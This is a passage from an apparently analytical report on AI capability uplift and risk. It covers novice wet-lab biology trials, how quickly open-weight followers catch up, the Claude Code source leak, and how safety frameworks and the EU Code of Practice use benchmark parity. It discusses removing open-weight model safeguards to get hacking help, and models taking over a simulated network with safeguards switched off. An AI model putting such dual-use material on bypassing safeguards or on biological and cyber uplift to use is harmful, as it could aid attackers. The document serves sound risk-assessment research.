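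Completions were rare partly because the endpoint required success at all three tasks. Suppose a novice has a 40% chance of succeeding at each task, and AI raises it to 48%. If the tasks are independent, the chance of completing all three rises from 6.4% to 11.1%. Groups of this size would average about five completions without AI and eight or nine with it, and chance could easily hide or reverse such a small difference. Active Site used the strict endpoint because failure at any one task would stop a real attempt to build a virus.

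The result still surprised most forecasters. In *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues surveyed 77 people, including virologists, biosecurity experts and "superforecasters", who have a record of accurate predictions. The median forecast was that 12% of novices would finish without AI and 27% with it. The virologists were furthest off, with medians of 30% and 40%, and had greatly overestimated what novices could do even without a model. After learning the result, forecasters expected 7% of an AI group to finish if Active Site repeated the trial in 2026, and 11% in 2030.

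### Larger gains at a computer

A study that involved no laboratory work found a much bigger effect. Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, gave 57 novices problems from eight sets of biology tasks, with up to 13 hours for the longest ones. Accuracy was about 5% for novices with only the internet and just over 17% for those with AI, or roughly three and a half times as high. The paper describes the AI group as 4.16 times as accurate, but that figure is an odds ratio (95% interval 2.63 to 6.87).

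The study was not a fully randomised trial. Ten people without a science background answered the short questions, alternating between using AI and not using it. The other 47, who could program, typically did one long task each, with or without AI. The results for short questions therefore come from very few people, although each person's answers with AI could be compared with their own answers without it.

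Novices with AI beat experts on three of the four tests for which Zhang and colleagues had expert scores. On a test about human pathogens, for example, the novices scored 41% and the experts 31%. The experts did better on the molecular biology test, with 33% to the novices' 25%. The experts had only 15 to 30 minutes per question and could not use AI, so the comparison doesn't show how novices would do against experts with the same models.

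The models often did better on their own than when novices used them. In the table, the models' figure for the Human Pathogen Capabilities Test is an average over several models, and their figure for Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of very hard questions, is the best model's result.

| Test | Novices with AI | Models alone |
|---|---|---|
| Molecular Biology Capabilities Test | 25.3% | 49.2% |
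| LAB-Bench | 42.2% | 60.5% |
| Human Pathogen Capabilities Test | 41.3% | 41.1% |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 27.8% | 21.1% |

Zhang and colleagues suggest that novices did better than the models on Humanity's Last Exam because working back and forth with a model helps more on open-ended questions. Another possible reason is that a few participants found questions from that test posted in full online. This may have raised some scores, even though the researchers then stopped collecting data for the test early.

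### The Los Alamos pilot

In *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory*, Romero-Severson, Harvey and colleagues (2025) tested ten Los Alamos National Laboratory employees who had never worked in a biology laboratory. Five could use OpenAI's o1 and the internet, and the other five could use only the internet. All ten attempted the same common three-day procedure.

Three of the five people with AI succeeded on the first attempt, compared with one of the five without. Chance could easily explain this difference. If AI made no difference and the same four people would have succeeded either way, random assignment would put at least three of them in the AI group 26% of the time.

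After a second attempt, there were four successes with AI and three without. The paper's account of the second attempts implies only two successes without AI, but a figure caption reproduced in *Press the Red Button, Dave* (2026), a commentary on the study, supports the total of three.

Experts also helped participants who got stuck, which probably raised success in both groups. Romero-Severson and colleagues conclude that their task was too easy to be a good test, because AI can't add much when most people succeed without it. Active Site's trial was too hard to be a good test.

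The pilot is more useful for showing how advice goes wrong. In early tests, a version of ChatGPT that could process video and speech kept telling volunteers to press a red button on machines that had none. Using o1 with text seemed to solve this, but some participants complained that its long answers slowed them down.

The British government's results are harder to compare because less detail is public. Transformer's *AI is making dangerous lab work accessible to novices, UK's AISI finds* reports that non-experts were almost five times as likely to write a feasible plan for recreating a virus with AI as with the internet alone. AISI also reports that novices can succeed at hard laboratory tasks with AI. Writing a plan is closer to what Zhang and colleagues tested than to what Active Site measured, so the large gain in planning is less surprising.

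### Why AI helped less in the laboratory

Chance alone probably doesn't explain the difference between the Active Site and Zhang results. Zhang and colleagues' odds ratio corresponds to a gain in accuracy of roughly 2.4 to 5.3 times. Active Site's combined estimate has an upper limit of 2.62, so the two intervals barely overlap. Older models can't explain the difference either, since participants in both studies used o3, Gemini 2.5 and Claude Opus 4.

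Lack of hands-on skill is the obvious explanation, but the evidence for it is mixed. Both of Active Site's groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource, ahead of any single model, perhaps because videos can show techniques that are hard to describe. Between the second and eighth weeks, AI users came to think the models had helped them less, while people without AI became more confident that a model would have helped. But more than half of the control group succeeded at growing cells, which experts had expected to be hard without a teacher.

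The models also gave bad advice. *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026) re-examined the DNA task using the AI group's notebooks and conversations. Before any hands-on work, participants had to choose materials and a method, which they could do entirely on a computer. According to the original analysis, 56 of the 60 people who requested materials asked for the right ones. Only 12 of them succeeded, so hands-on skill looked like the main obstacle.

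But many of the 56 had requested several alternatives and then used the wrong ones. Rodriguez and colleagues found that only 29 people used both the right materials and a workable method in their final attempt. Of those 29, 41% succeeded. Of the 48 who requested materials and failed, 31 therefore had a plan that could not have worked. Some of those 31 might have failed at the hands-on stage even with a good plan, and the people who planned correctly may have been more careful in the laboratory. Even so, lack of manual skill is a much less complete explanation after the recount.

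Novices may also have failed to elicit the models' best work. Four in ten of Active Site's AI users never uploaded a picture, though a model might have spotted a problem in a photograph that a beginner could not describe. Zhang and colleagues' study offers more direct evidence, because its models scored higher without human help. Most participants tried to check the models' answers, but about half were unsure what to do when models disagreed, and novices who can't judge an answer may reject a correct one.

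Active Site's heaviest AI users did not do detectably better at growing cells. This does not rule out poor elicitation, because the estimate was too imprecise to exclude a sizeable benefit, and users who send more messages don't necessarily ask better questions. Rodriguez and colleagues found that the 2025 models handled poorly written prompts much less well than 2026 models do. If that is right, some of the users' apparent lack of skill was a weakness of the models.

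The length of the work could also matter, as it seemed to in the hacking tests, because Active Site's participants had to get many steps right over several weeks. But Zhang and colleagues' results don't show a simple effect of length. AI users did no better than the control group on one long virology problem (53% to 58%), but did much better on part of a coding task (78% to 17%). The virology problem was unusual, though, because the researchers had given everyone the scientific paper describing the key method and had accidentally left out part of the instructions, which reduced how much a model could add.

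These explanations can all be partly true. The evidence that the models gave wrong advice is the most direct, because Rodriguez and colleagues could compare what participants used with what would have worked. But this evidence covers only one of the three core tasks, and the AI group did about as well as the control group on that task. The models' mistakes may have cancelled out the help they gave elsewhere.

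### What newer models might change

Four leading models came out while the trial was running, according to METR's account by one of the trial's co-authors. Four people spent more than a year preparing and running the trial. By the time such a trial produces results, the leading companies will usually have replaced the models it tested.

No published laboratory trial appears to have tested the models released in the second half of 2026, so the new evidence from those months is indirect. Rodriguez and colleagues report that 2026 models no longer make several of the mistakes that held back Active Site's participants, and they expect a new trial could find a larger benefit.

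Recent benchmarks suggest that models still make many mistakes. *BenchBench-Cloning* (2026) tests whether models can plan a complete DNA procedure. GPT-6 Astra, the strongest system tested, passed 27% of the protocol-development tasks. Given ten attempts at each, it failed to solve 14 of the 50. Failures came more often from errors in nearly correct plans than from missing basic knowledge, which was rarely the problem. An experienced biologist would routinely catch these errors, but a novice might not.

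*BenchBench-Protocol* (2026) found that models are comparatively good at drawing conclusions from experimental evidence and worse at tasks that depend on tacit knowledge or an expert's sense of the best approach. OpenAI's *Measuring how AI agents handle everyday wet-lab science* (November 2026) introduces a test based on raw experimental data, because charts and images chosen for scientific papers may be clearer than what scientists see in daily work. Better tests of this kind could bring benchmarks closer to laboratory work, but they still don't test how a person uses the model's answers.

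### Whether novices are the right people to study

Critics of these trials argue that people with some training are a greater concern than complete beginners. Someone who knows the basic techniques can ask precise questions, recognise a bad answer, and use a model to get past the one step they don't understand. They would benefit from a better model before beginners did, so a trial of beginners could give a reassuring result after the danger had grown. Past attackers have sometimes had a scientific education. For example, the FBI concluded that a US Army researcher sent the anthrax letters of 2001.

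The reply is that novices far outnumber experts. If 1,000 untrained people attempted something and AI raised each one's chance of success by 0.1 percentage points, the expected result would be one more success. Ten trained people would each need a gain of ten percentage points to have the same effect. Nobody knows how many people are in either group, so this argument doesn't settle which matters more. A trial of novices is useful, but it doesn't measure the effect on experts.

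Experts are harder to study because they are scarce and their experience varies too much for a fair comparison between, say, a recent graduate and a professor with 20 years' experience. One solution is to have each expert do two similar tasks in random order, one with AI and one without, and compare the two results. In its account of the Active Site trial, METR calls for researchers to start testing designs for expert trials now.

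Evidence about working scientists is also thin. Hall's *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments* describes a report by Google, Google DeepMind and MIT. The report found that researchers use AI heavily but get less help from it in the laboratory. This is a reason to doubt that experts' gains there are already very large, but a general finding about researchers is weak evidence of how much AI helps someone stuck on one particular step.

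### The comparison that biology lacks

All these trials compared people using AI with people working without it. None randomly assigned people to one of two models with equal benchmark scores, so they can't show whether such models are equally useful in a laboratory. Active Site's participants could switch freely between three companies' models, which was realistic but makes it impossible to tell how much each model contributed.

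Two models with equal test scores could easily differ in a way that matters to beginners. Suppose both do equally well on questions written by virologists, but when a beginner sends a vague description of a failed experiment, one asks for a photograph and the other confidently names the wrong cause. Beginners would probably do better with the model that asks, but the test would not reveal this, because its questions already contain the necessary details. Rodriguez and colleagues found an improvement in handling poor prompts, which suggests that models differ in this way.

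Two models with different scores could also be equally useful, as in the trial of medical advice, if beginners make the same manual mistakes with either.

Researchers have already tried the necessary trial design outside biology. METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) describes a pilot that randomly assigned people to use either Fable 5 or Opus 4.6 for the same programming job. The Fable 5 group took about 4.4 hours to get as far as the Opus 4.6 group got in eight. Those two models did not have matching benchmark scores, but the same method would work for two that did.

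A biology trial could do this without starting from scratch. Active Site's trial cost $1.9 million, but according to METR, most of the costs are fixed, so adding another model is straightforward once researchers have recruited participants. The number of participants is a bigger obstacle. To have an 80% chance of distinguishing a 6% completion rate from a 12% one, a trial would need about 350 people per model, more than four times as many as Active Site had in each group. Researchers could get more information from a smaller group by recording how far each person gets, as well as whether they finish.

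## How quickly a follower can acquire the missing parts

A follower that matches the leader on benchmarks may still lack other things, and how long it stays behind depends on how it can get them. It can download some in an afternoon, but it can get others only by having customers.

### What spreads and what stays

Scaffolds are the easiest part to acquire, because they are software and many are public. In Liu and Han's software repair tests, Claude Code had no consistent lead over two scaffolds that anyone can download. The research institute imec found similar results when it ran two open-weight models in three scaffolds, Codex, Claude Code and Pi. Every combination solved between 28 and 33 of 64 tasks. For this kind of work, a follower can have a competitive scaffold immediately.

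Connecting a scaffold to a customer's own programs takes longer, but some of that work carries over too. Cornelißen (2026) reports in *Cursor wird Grok Build* that Grok Build, SpaceX's coding agent, has a command that imports a customer's settings from Claude Code, including permissions and connections to outside tools.

Know-how spreads through publications and people. The *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026) explains how Cursor turned an open-weight model into a coding agent, down to the length of the texts it used at each stage. A rival can use the same method but would need its own data. Staff who change employers also take know-how with them, but outsiders can rarely see how much. Sometimes an acquisition moves a whole team at once, as when SpaceX bought Cursor in August 2026.

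A customer can give a new model immediate access to its own data, but the leader's records, such as users' reactions to its chatbot, mostly stay with the leader. To replace them, the follower has to attract its own users, make a deal with a company that has users, or pay people to judge its model's work. Paying people is expensive. Gradient's *Hidden Capabilities Revealed* (2026), a post by an investment firm that backs open-weight AI, estimates that the leading laboratories spend at least $10 billion to $15 billion a year on the reasoning of doctors, lawyers and other experts.

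### A follower that already had the users

Cursor had a popular code editor, a scaffold and a stream of user feedback before it had a strong model of its own. The argument for a long delay assumes the opposite order, in which a company has the new model and must then gather everything else. Cursor sold access to models from Anthropic and OpenAI, which also competed with it. The Decoder's *Cursor quietly built its new coding model* describes building a model as a strategic necessity for a company in that position.

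Cursor built Composer 2 on Kimi K2.5, a model whose weights Moonshot had published. The investor Tunguz notes that Kimi K2.5 was eight weeks old when Cursor launched Composer 2 in March 2026, while the American open-weight alternative was eight months old. Cursor had not announced that it used Kimi K2.5. After outsiders noticed, a Moonshot statement quoted by Willison (2026) confirmed it and said that Cursor had access through an authorised commercial partnership.

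Composer 2.5 followed two months later. Artificial Analysis' *Cursor's Composer 2.5* (2026) ranked it third on an independent index of coding agents, with a score of 62, up from 48 for Composer 2. Opus 4.7 in Claude Code scored 66 and GPT-5.5 in Codex scored 65, both at high-effort settings that cost about 10 to 60 times as much per task as Composer 2.5. Cursor's *Introducing Composer 2.5* says both versions started from the same Kimi checkpoint, so a better base model can't explain the improvement. Cursor trained the new version on 25 times as many artificial tasks. In one kind, an agent removes a feature from a working program, and the model must rebuild it so that the original tests pass.

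Cursor also fitted the model to its product by running the reinforcement learning in a simulated copy of its own scaffold, as *Cursor Fits Its Model to Its Agent* explains. In that scaffold, Composer 2.5 outscored Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5, which did better in their own developers' products. Testing Composer in Claude Code would help show how much of its success depends on the fit, but Cursor offers the model only through its own software.

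Cursor had a product near the top of the index about four months after Moonshot released the base model, which is strong evidence against the claim that followers always need a long time. It is weaker evidence that Cursor reached parity in real-world use, since the index consists of test tasks. Most of the improvement also came from one test, on hard software repairs, where Composer's score rose by 35 points. Its scores on the other two tests rose by 2 and 3 points. Cursor's new training tasks may have resembled the repair test more than the other two.

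Cursor's own training accounted for 85% of the computing that went into Composer 2.5, according to the company's *Composer*, so Cursor did not simply download a finished competitor. Computing power was then its main constraint, and when it announced a partnership with SpaceX in April 2026, Cursor said that a lack of it had held back its training. The agreement let SpaceX buy the company for $60 billion.

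The partnership also gave SpaceX access to Cursor's user data, which a rival can't download. Cursor's *Introducing Grok 4.5* says that the two companies trained this model, released in July, on trillions of tokens of Cursor's data, including records of how programmers worked with agents. A company willing to pay enough can therefore acquire user data within months. The data didn't put SpaceX in the lead, though. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reports that SpaceX's AI division claimed to beat some models from OpenAI and Anthropic, but not their largest and latest.

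Cursor's route has other weak points. It depends on somebody continuing to publish strong open-weight models. Cursor also attracted users partly by selling access to the leaders' models, which the leaders can withdraw. OpenAI planned to cut off Cursor's access on 12 November 2026, then extended the access without announcing a new cutoff date, according to AlternativeTo's *SpaceX rebrands Cursor as Grok Build* (2026).

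### When Claude Code's source came out

On 31 March 2026 Anthropic accidentally published the source code of Claude Code, about 512,000 lines. InfoQ's *Anthropic Accidentally Exposes Claude Code Source via npm Source Map File* (2026) reports that a release of the program included a file that let anyone reconstruct the readable code, and that people copied the code to multiple public repositories within hours. Anthropic told Expert Insights, in *Anthropic Accidentally Leaks Claude Code Source In npm Release Mistake* (2026), that the release exposed no sensitive customer data or credentials. Botmonster Tech's *The Claude Code source leak* (2026) describes how other programmers soon wrote a new version in different programming languages, which spread quickly on GitHub.

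Rivals could now study the scaffold of a leading product in detail, but they did not get the Claude models, their training data or the records of how people used them. How much the code was worth to rivals depends on how closely Anthropic had fitted the scaffold and the models to each other. Gundlach and colleagues point out that copying either one alone brings little benefit if the scaffold works well only with its own model. If a scaffold works well with any model, releasing it could improve many models at once.

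Claude Code's design probably gave a rival little help with software repairs, since public scaffolds already did about as well. The design might have helped more with reproducing the results of scientific papers, where Claude Code had a large lead. But testers measured that lead only with Claude models, so another model might not benefit.

A developer can also make a scaffold less useful to copy by having it rely on programs that run only on the developer's servers. Gundlach and colleagues suggest this as a protection against theft. Gradient reports that Moonshot already does something similar with Kimi Code: anyone may reuse the part that runs on the customer's computer, but that part connects to closed tools on Moonshot's side.

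### Learning from a stronger model's outputs

A follower can also train its own model to produce outputs similar to a stronger model's, which is called distillation. If the leader's model has learned from millions of users to ask for a missing detail before editing a login page, its answers will show that habit, and a follower can copy it without seeing the users' reactions. Distillation gives the follower some of the benefit of the leader's feedback, but it doesn't provide new reactions to the follower's own mistakes or a customer's logs.

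How much distillation helps is disputed. Interconnects' *Claude Mythos and misguided open-weight fearmongering* says that it helps open-weight models keep pace on key benchmarks somewhat, but not necessarily by much. According to Gradient, the White House accused Moonshot in July 2026 of distilling Anthropic's Fable model to build Kimi K3. The same month, twenty-five organisations signed an open letter urging policymakers not to treat distillation as misappropriation.

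Kimi K3's results show what a follower may still lack after catching up on an overall score. Gradient compares models' results on tests by Vals AI, an evaluator that uses private questions and runs every model in the same scaffold. On the overall index, Fable 5 scored 75.1%, Opus 5 74.8% and Kimi K3 74.7%. But on legal research, Opus 5 scored 55.3% and Kimi K3 44.2%, and on assigning medical billing codes, Opus 5 ranked first and Kimi K3 eighteenth. Since the scaffold was the same, these gaps come mainly from the models, and distillation, if Moonshot used it, had not closed them.

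Gradient attributes the gaps to the expert judgements that the leading laboratories buy. That would explain why the gaps are largest in law, medicine and tax, where a program can't easily check an answer, and small in coding, where it often can. But Vals AI's results don't show what caused the gaps, and Gradient's interest in companies that sell specialised AI gives it a reason to emphasise expertise.

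### Will scaffolds matter less or more?

If future models need less help from scaffolds, a follower will have one fewer thing to acquire. A capable enough model might write the tools it needs as it works. Developers may also settle on a few good designs, and switching scaffolds would then make little difference. The results from imec and from Liu and Han fit this prediction, but only for well-defined programming tasks.

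Gundlach and colleagues think it more likely that scaffolds will stay as important as they are now or become more important. They expect scaffolds to coordinate several models on longer jobs, and companies to use more computing power to improve them. Both changes would favour rich developers. GPT-6 Astra's results on ARC-AGI-3 depended heavily on the scaffold, which is some evidence for this view.

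The two predictions conflict less than they seem to, because differences between good general-purpose scaffolds could keep shrinking while the fit between a model and its own scaffold becomes more important. Moonshot reports that Kimi K3 scored 88.3% on a test of command-line work in its own scaffold, while Vals AI measured 80.9% using its standard scaffold. The fit probably accounts for less than the full 7.4-point gap, because Moonshot reported its best result across scaffolds and the two testers may have used different settings.

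Joint training makes a scaffold harder to copy, but a follower can still jointly train its own model and scaffold, as Moonshot and Cursor have. Joint training protects a leader better against companies that make only scaffolds and can't train the model. Gundlach and colleagues warn that a new Claude model could perform worse in an outsider's scaffold than the old one did.

AI systems may also speed up the building of scaffolds. SpaceX says a small team using Grok Build's own agents rewrote the product in a few weeks instead of the several months it had expected (Faisal, 2026, *Cursor Is Now Grok Build*). But SpaceX was advertising the tool that did the work, and rewriting a program whose behaviour is already known is easier than finding a better design. Agents can also build practice tasks. Cursor says groups of agents built training environments for Grok 4.5, some of which would have taken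 hundreds of engineers months to build.

Automatic improvement works best where a program can score each attempt, but it can then produce scaffolds that contain recipes for one benchmark, like those *Harness-Delta Attribution* found. A company's real work is harder to score clearly, so even a follower with excellent AI engineers, human or automated, may still have to wait for customer feedback to learn which changes help.

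### A simple forecasting model

A forecaster can write the argument for a delay as

date of operational parity = date of benchmark parity + time to acquire the missing parts

Suppose that a follower's model matches the leader's on benchmarks on 1 January. The follower then needs 2 months to build a scaffold, 4 months to learn how customers should use the model, and 9 months to collect enough user feedback. If it does all three at once, the longest determines the delay:

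max(2, 4, 9) = 9 months

and it reaches operational parity on 1 October. If it does them one after another, the delay is

2 + 4 + 9 = 15 months

and it reaches operational parity on 1 April of the following year.

Most real cases will fall somewhere in between, because some parts depend on others. Users can't give feedback until they have a product to use, so collecting feedback might have to wait for the scaffold. The delay is then 2 + 9 = 11 months, with the 4 months of learning happening during that time. Copying a scaffold instantly would save the follower two months in this case, but nothing if it does everything at once. Even a very good leaked scaffold may therefore bring operational parity only slightly closer.

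The delay can also be zero. A follower that starts all three jobs nine months before its model catches up will have finished them by 1 January. A company with an established product, like Cursor, may have finished them before it has a competitive model.

The delay can be negative only if strength in one part makes up for weakness in another. Suppose a product's score on real work is the sum of points for its model and points for everything around it. The leader gets 60 for its model and 20 for the rest, for a total of 80. A follower that gets 25 for the rest needs only 55 for its model to match that. If its model gains one point a month, it matches the leader on real work five months before it matches the leader's model. But if the job requires a minimum level of ability that the follower's model hasn't reached, a better scaffold won't help.

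All these examples assume that the leader stands still. Suppose instead that the leader has 9 million useful reactions from users and gains another half a million a month, while the follower starts with none and gains 1.5 million a month. The follower would need 6 months to match the leader's current total, but

9 / (1.5 − 0.5) = 9 months

to catch up with the growing one. If the leader collects reactions at least as fast as the follower, the follower never catches up by this measure.

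Counting reactions probably makes the follower's task look harder than it is, because later reactions usually add less than earlier ones and old ones go out of date. The follower needs only enough recent reactions to do the job equally well, which may be far fewer than the leader has, except on rare kinds of work.

The equation also shows why faster progress on benchmarks can lengthen the delay. Suppose distillation brings benchmark parity forward by three months, but the follower still has to wait until October for enough user feedback. The date of operational parity doesn't change, so the delay grows from 9 months to 12. A forecaster who added the old 9 months to the new benchmark date would predict operational parity three months too early.

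### Measurements and guesses

Researchers have measured some of the quantities in this model, but not the ones that matter most for a long delay.

| Quantity | Evidence | How firm it is |
|---|---|---|
| Date of benchmark parity | lags of about two to eight months, depending on the test | measured, with large disagreements |
| Time to copy a scaffold | hours for Claude Code's source | measured for copying, but not for fitting it to a customer's work |
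| Time to turn an open-weight model into a strong coding agent | about four months from Kimi K2.5 to Composer 2.5 | one case, and the company already had users and a scaffold |
| Time to collect enough user feedback | no direct measurement for language models | guess |
| Time for users to adapt to another model | studies of learning with one model | guess |
| How far one part can replace another | no direct measurement | guess |

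Published estimates of the whole delay are judgements too. Interconnects estimates that an open-weight model reproduces a closed laboratory's capability 6 to 18 months after the laboratory first has it. That period starts before the leader's model reaches the public, so adding it to a benchmark lag would count some months twice. Interconnects also says a follower needs enough computing power to run the model, which is not among the four ingredients. It guesses that a model the size of Mythos Preview might need about 100 advanced chips, at a cost of roughly $10,000 a day. A follower with the weights and the scaffold could still lack the computing power to serve many customers.

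A researcher could measure the delay directly by recording when a follower's model first matched a particular older model in a common scaffold and when customers first got equally good results from the follower's product. Indexes of finished products would help with the second date if their tests stayed the same for long enough. But *Coding Agent Benchmarks* shows that Artificial Analysis had changed the makeup of its index by November, so Composer 2.5's score of 62 in May can't be compared with the newest agents' scores.

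## How risk assessments should weigh benchmark parity

Regulators and developers often have to make safety decisions before anyone knows how long a follower will take to catch up. These include whether to allow a model's release, how well its developer must guard it against theft, and how urgently other organisations should repair their software. Benchmark scores are available early, so these decisions often rest on a claim that one model does or doesn't match another.

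### Parity as an argument for release

Marginal risk is the risk a model adds beyond what already available models and tools make possible:

marginal risk = expected harm with the release − expected harm without it

Developers who want to publish a model's weights often argue that doing so would make little difference because an equally capable model is already on the market. But equal scores support that argument only if people can get the same help from the existing model, and often they can't. Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) reports that in OpenAI's tests, GPT-5.6-Cyber, a version for approved security workers, responded to 95% of requests for advanced cybersecurity work, while the ordinary GPT-5.6 Sol responded to 1.5%. If another company published an open-weight model that matched Sol on hacking benchmarks run without safeguards, the scores would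 suggest that the release made no difference, but anyone could remove the new model's safeguards and get help that Sol refuses to give.

A new model can also add more risk than matching scores imply when the older model is the weaker product. For example, the older model may be less useful to a criminal than its scores suggest because it has no suitable scaffold, while the new model comes with one.

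Interconnects warns against assuming that a strong open-weight model is dangerous. People called open models extremely dangerous when OpenAI withheld GPT-2's weights in 2019 and again when it released GPT-4 in 2023, and both scares passed. Interconnects adds that strong open models make the danger easier to judge, because outsiders can study them. But it concedes that the threat to computer networks is more tangible than the earlier fears, so the false alarms are only weak evidence about the current threat.

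### What the EU's Code of Practice requires

The EU's general-purpose AI Code of Practice, a voluntary way for developers to comply with the EU's AI Act, gives one kind of parity claim a formal status. Under the European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, a developer may treat a new model as "similarly safe or safer" than a reference model with regard to a particular risk, such as cyberattacks, on three conditions:

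1. The developer doesn't reasonably foresee any materially different way for the harm to come about.
2. On light-weight benchmarks of general ability and of the dangerous skill, the new model's scores are all lower than or equal to the reference model's, within a negligible margin of error. The developer may disregard minor increases in capability that don't materially raise the risk.
3. The developer knows of no difference in capabilities, tendencies or safeguards that could foreseeably cause a material increase in the risk, and has no other reasonable grounds to think the risk is materially higher.

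The developer must also leave a wide safety margin for measurement errors and missing information.

The reference model must either have been on the market before the Commission published the chapter or have passed a full risk assessment, in which case the EU's AI Office must have received the report. There must be no other reason to think its risks unacceptable. The developer must also know the model well. Under the Code, developers are assumed to know their own models well, but another company's only if they have everything a full assessment would need, including the model's parameters. A company therefore can't normally claim this status by matching a rival's closed model on benchmarks. The provision mainly lets a company compare a new model with its own older one.

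A developer whose model qualifies doesn't have to arrange independent outside evaluations or give outside evaluators free access after release. It may not have to publish summaries of its safety documents either, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice*. If the reference model later loses its status, the developer has six months to find another or complete the steps it skipped.

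The third condition prevents a decision based on benchmark scores alone. It doesn't mention tools, but its last clause would cover a new scaffold that clearly made the model more dangerous. The requirement for a full assessment should also stop a developer from making a series of small increases, using each lightly checked model as the reference for the next.

Saturated benchmarks are a bigger weakness. GPT-5.5 looked equal to Mythos Preview on them, even though Mythos Preview was much better at developing exploits. A developer could honestly report equal scores for a model that was a large advance, and would then be free to skip the outside evaluators who might have noticed the advance.

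The Code's rules on theft also use marginal risk. A developer doesn't have to meet the security commitment for a model whose capabilities are "inferior" to those of at least one model anyone can download, presumably because a thief would gain little. The exemption doesn't specify which capabilities count. Kimi K3 led a ranking of front-end coding but was far behind the best American models at building exploits. A closed model that was worse than Kimi K3 overall but better at building exploits would be well worth stealing. The Code tells developers to interpret every rule in light of its aim of reducing systemic risk, which counts against comparing overall scores alone.

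The Code's standard for full evaluations is closer to operational parity. Developers must elicit a model's capabilities at least as skillfully as the relevant misusers could, and must match the scaffolds and tools they expect people to use with the model. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025) compares eight developers' published testing with this standard. It notes that Anthropic varied the token limits in its hacking tests of Claude Sonnet 4.5.

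### When a rival's release changes the rules

Developers also write their own safety frameworks, which describe what they will do as their models become more dangerous. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* notes that xAI and Magic, unlike most other companies, rely heavily on benchmark scores in theirs.

A template that METR wrote for companies trailing the leading AI developers uses benchmark parity as a warning sign. A company can rely on tests that are easy to run while its models score substantially lower than human experts and the leading models of a fixed date, such as early 2024. Once its models no longer score substantially lower, the company has to test more thoroughly and may need stronger safeguards. This is a sensible use of benchmarks because a false alarm mostly leads to extra testing. The fixed date also keeps the threshold from rising as the leading models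 improve.

Other clauses allow a developer to lower its safeguards when a rival catches up. The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework lets OpenAI relax its requirements if another company releases a highly capable model without comparable protection. OpenAI must first rigorously confirm the facts and judge that the change won't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It must also announce the change and remain more protective than the rival. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy had a similar clause in 2025. If a rival passed a danger threshold without equivalent safeguards, Anthropic might lower its own because it would be adding little risk. It would then acknowledge the overall danger and press the US government to regulate.

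Benchmark parity is poor evidence for invoking such a clause. Kimi K3 lacked leading hacking ability, but someone who looked only at its overall scores in July might have concluded that this ability was about to become free to download. A leading company that relaxed its hacking safeguards for that reason would have given the public an ability that Kimi K3 didn't provide. Before relaxing safeguards, a developer needs evidence that people can already do the harmful thing with the rival's model.

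### Lag estimates as preparation time

Open-weight models lagged the best closed models on hacking by six to ten months through most of 2025. By July 2026, the lag had narrowed to four to seven months. AISI treats this lag as preparation time. Defenders who can use the best closed models have that long to find and repair weaknesses before similar capabilities may become available without the same safeguards.

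Many attackers already have working scaffolds, so a new open-weight model may be useful to them almost immediately. Defenders would have longer if attackers also needed months to acquire other parts, as in the forecasting model for a follower's product. Attackers may not even have to wait for a new open-weight model. In November, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) said that attackers were using cheap open models or buying access from illegal resellers of closed ones, according to Martin's *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* (2026).

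AISI warns that its estimate doesn't predict whether open-weight models will reproduce the jumps that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 made in April. Anthropic's account of GLM-5.3 suggests that an open-weight model could build complete exploits about five months after Mythos Preview. Preparation time helps only if defenders use it, and by November developers had marked very few of the flaws on Anthropic's public list as fixed.

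### When a missing part makes little difference

Assessors may overestimate the danger of a follower's model by treating it as equal to that of the model it matches on benchmarks, when a misuser would need something the follower's model lacks. They may also underestimate the danger because the product is clumsy, even though a misuser needs little of what customers need. An agent that repaired the login page correctly one time in fifty would be worthless to the company, but one that got past the login page one time in fifty might be good enough for a criminal, as long as nobody noticed the failures.

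Suppose an attack with the leader's model succeeds 2% of the time, and missing parts halve this to 1% for the follower's. If each attempt succeeds with probability *p*, independently of the others, the chance of at least one success in *n* attempts is

1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*

| Attempts | Leader's model (2%) | Follower's model (1%) |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 9.6% | 4.9% |
| 50 | 63.6% | 39.5% |
| 500 | over 99.9% | 99.3% |

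Over five attempts, the missing parts halve the risk. Over 500, they hardly change it.

This calculation is right when one success is enough to do the damage. If each success does separate harm, as when a gang extorts one company after another, the expected number of successes matters more. Over 500 attempts, that number is ten with the leader's model and five with the follower's, so the missing parts still halve the expected harm.

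The attempts also have to be independent. Suppose half of all attackers can't succeed without the missing part, and the other half succeed 2% of the time. The average success rate is again 1%, but an attacker picked at random now has only about a 50% chance of any success in 500 attempts, because repetition helps only those who can succeed without the part.

Detection matters as well. Say that each attempt succeeds with probability *p*, gets the attacker caught and stopped with probability *q*, and otherwise leaves the attacker free to try again. The chance of ever succeeding is

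*p* / (*p* + *q*)

If defenders catch one attempt in a thousand, that chance is about 95% for the leader's model and 91% for the follower's. If they catch one in ten, it falls to about 17% and 9%, so the missing parts again nearly double the chance. How much an assessor should discount a follower's model therefore depends on whether attempts take few resources, can be repeated and go undetected.

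### What the Zero Energy test implies

Zero Energy, the newest hacking test from the AI Security Institute (AISI), shows how hard it is to judge those things from a simulation. The test imitates the network of a company doing sensitive research. AISI had left a weak route for models to find in its earlier simulated networks, but it left none in this one. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that both OpenAI models took over the network without human help in every completed run. The table adds figures from Constantin (2026), *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*.

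| Model | Completed runs solved | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | none | | |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |

Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) describes the conditions, several of which made the task easier than a real attack.

- AISI switched off the models' cyber safeguards, so the results don't show what ordinary customers could do.
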